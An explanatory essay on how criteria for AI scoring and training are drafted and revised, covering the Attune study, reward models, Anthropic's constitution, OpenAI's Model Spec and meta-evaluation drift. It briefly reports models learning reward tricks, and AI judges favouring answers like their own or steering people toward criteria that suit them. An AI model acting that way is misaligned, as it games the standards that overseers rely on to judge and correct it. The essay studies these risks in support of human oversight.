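Even a good new criterion is useful only if the AI system applies it as intended. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 practitioners to correct a language model's scores by chatting with it. After each request, the software rewrote the model's instructions and scored everything again. One participant wanted a local change but saw every score recalculated, while another wanted a broad change that affected very few candidates. Someone at the foundation who edits its rubric could be equally surprised by the new ranking.

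The researchers then built Attune, which gives users more direct control. A language model first compares many pairs of cases, says which is better or calls a tie, and gives reasons. Attune merges these reasons into a list of criteria. It then looks for scores that fit the comparisons as well as possible, by minimising

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where vᵢ is 1 if the scores contradict comparison i and 0 if they don't. The weight wᵢ is twice as large for a tie as for a win. Finally, Attune describes in words what the cases with each score have in common.

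Suppose the model prefers application X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No set of scores can satisfy all three comparisons, but three orders each contradict only one. If the user moves Z to the top score, Attune treats this as fixed, and the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons is then Z, X, Y. Users can also edit the rules, add or remove criteria, and set a target for how many cases should get each score.

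Attune's criteria therefore come from the model's comparisons, and the user's judgements correct the result. Chopra and colleagues tested how well this worked on 86 patient records from a simulated disaster, 500 student essays and 500 products that a shop might show for a search. They compared Attune with software that automatically improves a model's instructions, and gave both the same information. The table shows how often each system's score exactly matched the experts', with the improved instructions first and Attune second.

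| Information supplied | Patients | Essays | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the task | 36% / 60% | 12% / 18% | 54% / 56% |
| One example for each score | 46% / 63% | 31% / 43% | 54% / 57% |
| How many cases should get each score | 44% / 58% | 46% / 61% | 52% / 64% |
| Existing scoring guidelines | 78% / 86% | 41% / 58% | 56% / 62% |

Attune did better in every comparison, but people could still add a lot to the model's own criteria. On the patient records, existing guidelines raised its accuracy from 60% to 86%. On the essays, accuracy rose from 18% to 61% once Attune was given the number of essays that should get each score, which suggests that it had misjudged the scale more than the relative quality of the essays.

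The test shows that people can use Attune to make a model apply a standard more accurately, which mostly addresses prediction errors. Because the test treats the experts' scores as correct, it can't show whether Attune helps anyone discover that the standard is wrong.

### What experts did with the model's criteria

Chopra and colleagues also watched eight specialists in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation use Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. One, who was scoring essays about the effects of computers, clicked on two of the criteria to see which essays met them. Essays that discussed positive effects had scored 8 and essays that discussed negative effects had scored 7, so the participant suspected that the model was biased towards one point of view. An emergency surgeon noticed that the patient's age was missing and added it, because losing blood is more dangerous for a child.

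But the participants quickly trusted the criteria. Most agreed that the list was complete, checked it once and rarely went back to it. Some were reassured when they added a criterion and none of the cases met it, but this shows only that one addition made no difference to those cases.

Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can find only criteria that show up in the cases it compares. If the foundation's applicants never mention whether anyone else would pay for their project, comparing their applications is unlikely to produce that criterion. The researchers also warn that the model's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its judgements, and that a neat list of criteria can look more objective than it is.

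### Letting AI draft the principles

A more ambitious proposal is to have AI draft the principles. People answer questions and discuss them. The AI turns their answers into principles and shows what each would mean in concrete cases. When people dislike a result, they may discover an exception they forgot to mention or a value the AI missed. They criticise the draft and the AI revises it. The AI can also point out when a criticism contradicts an earlier answer, so people have to decide which one they meant.

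Suppose the foundation's board members say they want to avoid paying for work that others would fund. The AI drafts the rule "reject any project that has another sponsor" and shows that it would exclude a malaria trial for which a company has donated the drugs. The board objects, and the next draft excludes a project only if someone else would probably pay most of its costs. Without the malaria example, board members who agreed with the first rule in the abstract might not have noticed the problem.

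An AI system that could revise a draft until it predicted no more objections from the board would still need to show the board at least some drafts. Otherwise, nobody would know whether its predictions were right, and the board's values may change. People also give different answers when a question is worded differently, so the AI's choice of questions and examples could influence the principles before anyone sees a draft.

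The full procedure remains a proposal, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has tried something related in a project it calls collective alignment. It collected views from more than 1,000 people around the world and turned them into guidelines. OpenAI then reviewed these internally and decided which views to reflect when it updated its rules for how its models should behave.

### How criteria become part of a model

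The foundation's AI system reads the rubric each time it scores an application, so a new rubric can take effect immediately. Criteria used in training, by contrast, change the model's behaviour before anyone uses it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, describes the standard training method, which relies on people's comparisons of answers.

First, people look at pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher numbers to the kinds of answers people picked. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers answer P to answer Q is

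1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_P − r_Q))

where r_P and r_Q are the two rewards. If P's reward is higher by 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer P about 73% of the time. Finally, developers repeatedly adjust the main model so that its answers earn higher rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons.

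Developers can also use a rubric, where another model grades each answer on written criteria and the weighted total becomes the reward. Suppose answer P gets 6 for accuracy and 9 for friendliness, while answer Q gets 9 and 5. If accuracy counts for 40% and friendliness for 60%, P scores 7.8 and Q scores 6.6, so training pushes the model towards answers like P. If developers change the weights to 70% and 30%, P scores 6.9 and Q scores 7.8, so training pushes the model towards answers like Q.

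With stored grades, changing the criterion takes seconds. But a person's note that one response is better than another doesn't record why, so nobody can recalculate it for a new criterion. Developers may have to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. With either method, the main model also keeps the behavior it learned under the old criterion until further training changes it.

Developers can also revise a rubric partway through training, for example to penalise a trick the model has just learned. But rewards from before and after the revision are not comparable, because a higher average could mean either that the answers improved or that the new rubric is easier to satisfy. To tell the difference, developers need people to judge answers from both periods by the same standard.

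### Anthropic's constitution

Two companies publish long documents that set out how they want their models to behave. One of them, Anthropic, calls its document a constitution. It published the first version in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, partly because its Claude models struggled to apply the old instructions to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that the company uses the new version directly in training, including to create training data and rank responses.

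In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules. They worry that if they trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that wasn't in the person's interest, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping people. A bad criterion in training could therefore affect behaviour that nobody meant it to cover.

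Askell and colleagues also give very high priority to Claude not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Training is imperfect, so any version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views. This priority is meant to keep the other criteria open to revision even if Claude disagrees with a correction. They admit to some discomfort about this, since they also want Claude to act on good values of its own.

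Anthropic's staff led the drafting of the constitution. They expect to revise it and think parts of it may later look "deeply wrong". People outside the company commented on drafts, including AI safety researchers, legal scholars, a philosopher and a Catholic bishop. Several Claude models also commented and often wrote first versions of passages. Anthropic asks current models for feedback and wants to develop more formal ways for them to disagree.

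Claude's approval of its constitution is weak evidence that the constitution is right, because Anthropic trains Claude on it and hopes that Claude will endorse it. An objection may be more informative because it arises despite that training, but it could also come from a fault in the training. Either way, people have to examine the reason Claude gives.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to its document, the Model Spec, and staff from a broad range of departments approve the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Changes usually start with public feedback, problems found in testing, new policies or new abilities. The company aims for the Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of what its models currently do.

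OpenAI makes a good case for writing detailed criteria even when a model could work from a short goal. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would decide what the words meant. Askell and colleagues accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules, but argue that it handles unforeseen situations better. Detailed rules are easier to keep open to revision because critics can point to the sentence they want changed.

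The latest version of the Model Spec moves some way towards general values. OpenAI announced it on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Its five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI also added guidance on context and oversight, changed some default behaviours and dropped much of its detailed advice on style. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the document now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

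A new structure doesn't necessarily mean new criteria. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions of the Model Spec similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. Examples are most useful when they show which of two conflicting values should take priority.

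OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company publishes a set of test scenarios that check how closely its models follow the Spec. These tests can show that training has lagged behind a revision, but like any compliance check, they cannot show that a rule is bad.

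### Criteria that suit the model

If training teaches a model behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI tries to change either the model or the Spec. Changing the Spec makes sense if the behaviour shows that a rule is bad. But it could also lower the standard to match what the model already does, much as a developer might relax a criterion because the model can't meet it.

This could happen more subtly when a model helps to write the criteria. Ulurmak and Kurban review evidence that language models acting as judges may favour answers that come from related models or resemble their own. They can also favour answers with headings and bulleted lists over plainer ones with the same content. If the foundation asked one of these models what makes a good application, the model could suggest "clear structure" and give too little weight to an unusual idea in untidy prose.

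That is an inference from studies of how models judge, which didn't test how models draft criteria. The dietitians who copied features of AI answers into their criteria are more direct evidence, but ambiguous. Attune's users trusted its criteria quickly, but Chopra and colleagues did not measure whether that trust was justified. The worry is reasonable enough to justify precautions, though nobody knows how large the effect is.

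### Judges that agree with one another

An organisation might guard against one model's preferences by asking several models to check the criteria or the scores. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three AI judges each match specialists' verdicts on 80% of applications. If their errors are independent, the majority verdict will match the specialists about 90% of the time. If all three are wrong about the same applications, it will match only 80% of the time, even though the judges always agree.

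Ulurmak and Kurban call a more serious version of this problem "meta-evaluation drift", in which models that evaluate other models become consistent with one another while departing from human judgement. Each layer of checking can strengthen a preference the models share, such as favouring fluency over accuracy.

Revising the criteria could make the drift worse. Three AI judges might agree closely about whether an application is well written but disagree about whether a rural clinic could use the treatment. If the foundation drops the criteria the judges disagree about, its scores will look more reliable each year, but it will be selecting for good writing and neglecting whether anyone can use the results.

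Ulurmak and Kurban present meta-evaluation drift as a risk drawn from their survey of 373 studies and do not demonstrate it experimentally. Research on biased AI judges makes such drift plausible, but whether it happens in a given organisation, and how fast, is an open question.

### Keeping a human standard for comparison

People can protect their standards here too by criticising their own criteria before they see an AI system's criticism. Castañeda and colleagues leave open whether people should do this, but it takes little time. Each board member at the foundation could write down what the rubric misses before reading the model's suggestions.

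The board should also collect proposals from several sources, such as readers, rejected applicants and models from different companies. It could remove the names from the proposals before discussing them, so that members don't defer to a proposal or dismiss it because it came from an AI. Models from different companies may still share preferences if they learned from similar data, so they can't replace the readers and applicants.

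The most important safeguard is a fixed set of cases that people have judged without AI. Attune's users built small sets like this by marking the scores they thought were correct, which let them see whether each change brought the system closer to their judgement. But each user marked only three to eight cases. A rubric that matches someone's judgement 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of matching it on five cases out of five, so a perfect result on so few cases is weak evidence that the rubric is reliable.

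The foundation could have two readers judge each of 100 past applications. Every reader would judge ten, which takes about five hours. The margin of error on an agreement rate of 80% would be about eight percentage points. The AI system that proposes criteria should not see these judgements, because it could then fit its proposals to them.

Fixed cases can also preserve old criteria. If the board decides that feasibility matters less, some of the old judgements will no longer reflect what it wants, and a better rubric could get a worse result against them. People should then judge the affected cases again, and the foundation should keep a record of the earlier judgements and the reason for the change. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly recommend combining stable test items with new ones and periodic checks by people. An AI system should not update the human judgements, because they would no longer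 be an independent check.

### What AI might notice that people miss

Despite these worries, AI may be able to help, because people's own criteria are full of gaps and it is often easier to recognise a good criterion than to think of one. A board of similar people may share blind spots, and none of its members has time to compare thousands of applications. If an AI system suggests 50 possible omissions, the board can discard 48 and still benefit from the other two. The system can then quickly find real applications where adding either of those two criteria would change the decision.

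InDecision showed people options they had not considered, and Attune helped a participant see a preference that would have been hard to find by reading essays one at a time. Neither study tested whether people with AI help find more of the important omissions than people working alone, or whether their revised criteria lead to better decisions.

An experiment could test whether AI helps people find missing criteria and whether it steers them towards criteria that favour its own answers. Researchers could remove two important criteria from a rubric for medical advice and ask 300 people to improve it. A third would work alone, a third with model X and a third with model Y. The researchers would count how many people in each group restored the missing criteria. Other people would then use the revised rubrics to grade answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each answer. If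 X's answers did better under the rubrics written with X's help than under those written with Y's help, the models would have steered people towards their own strengths, even if they had also helped people find the missing criteria.
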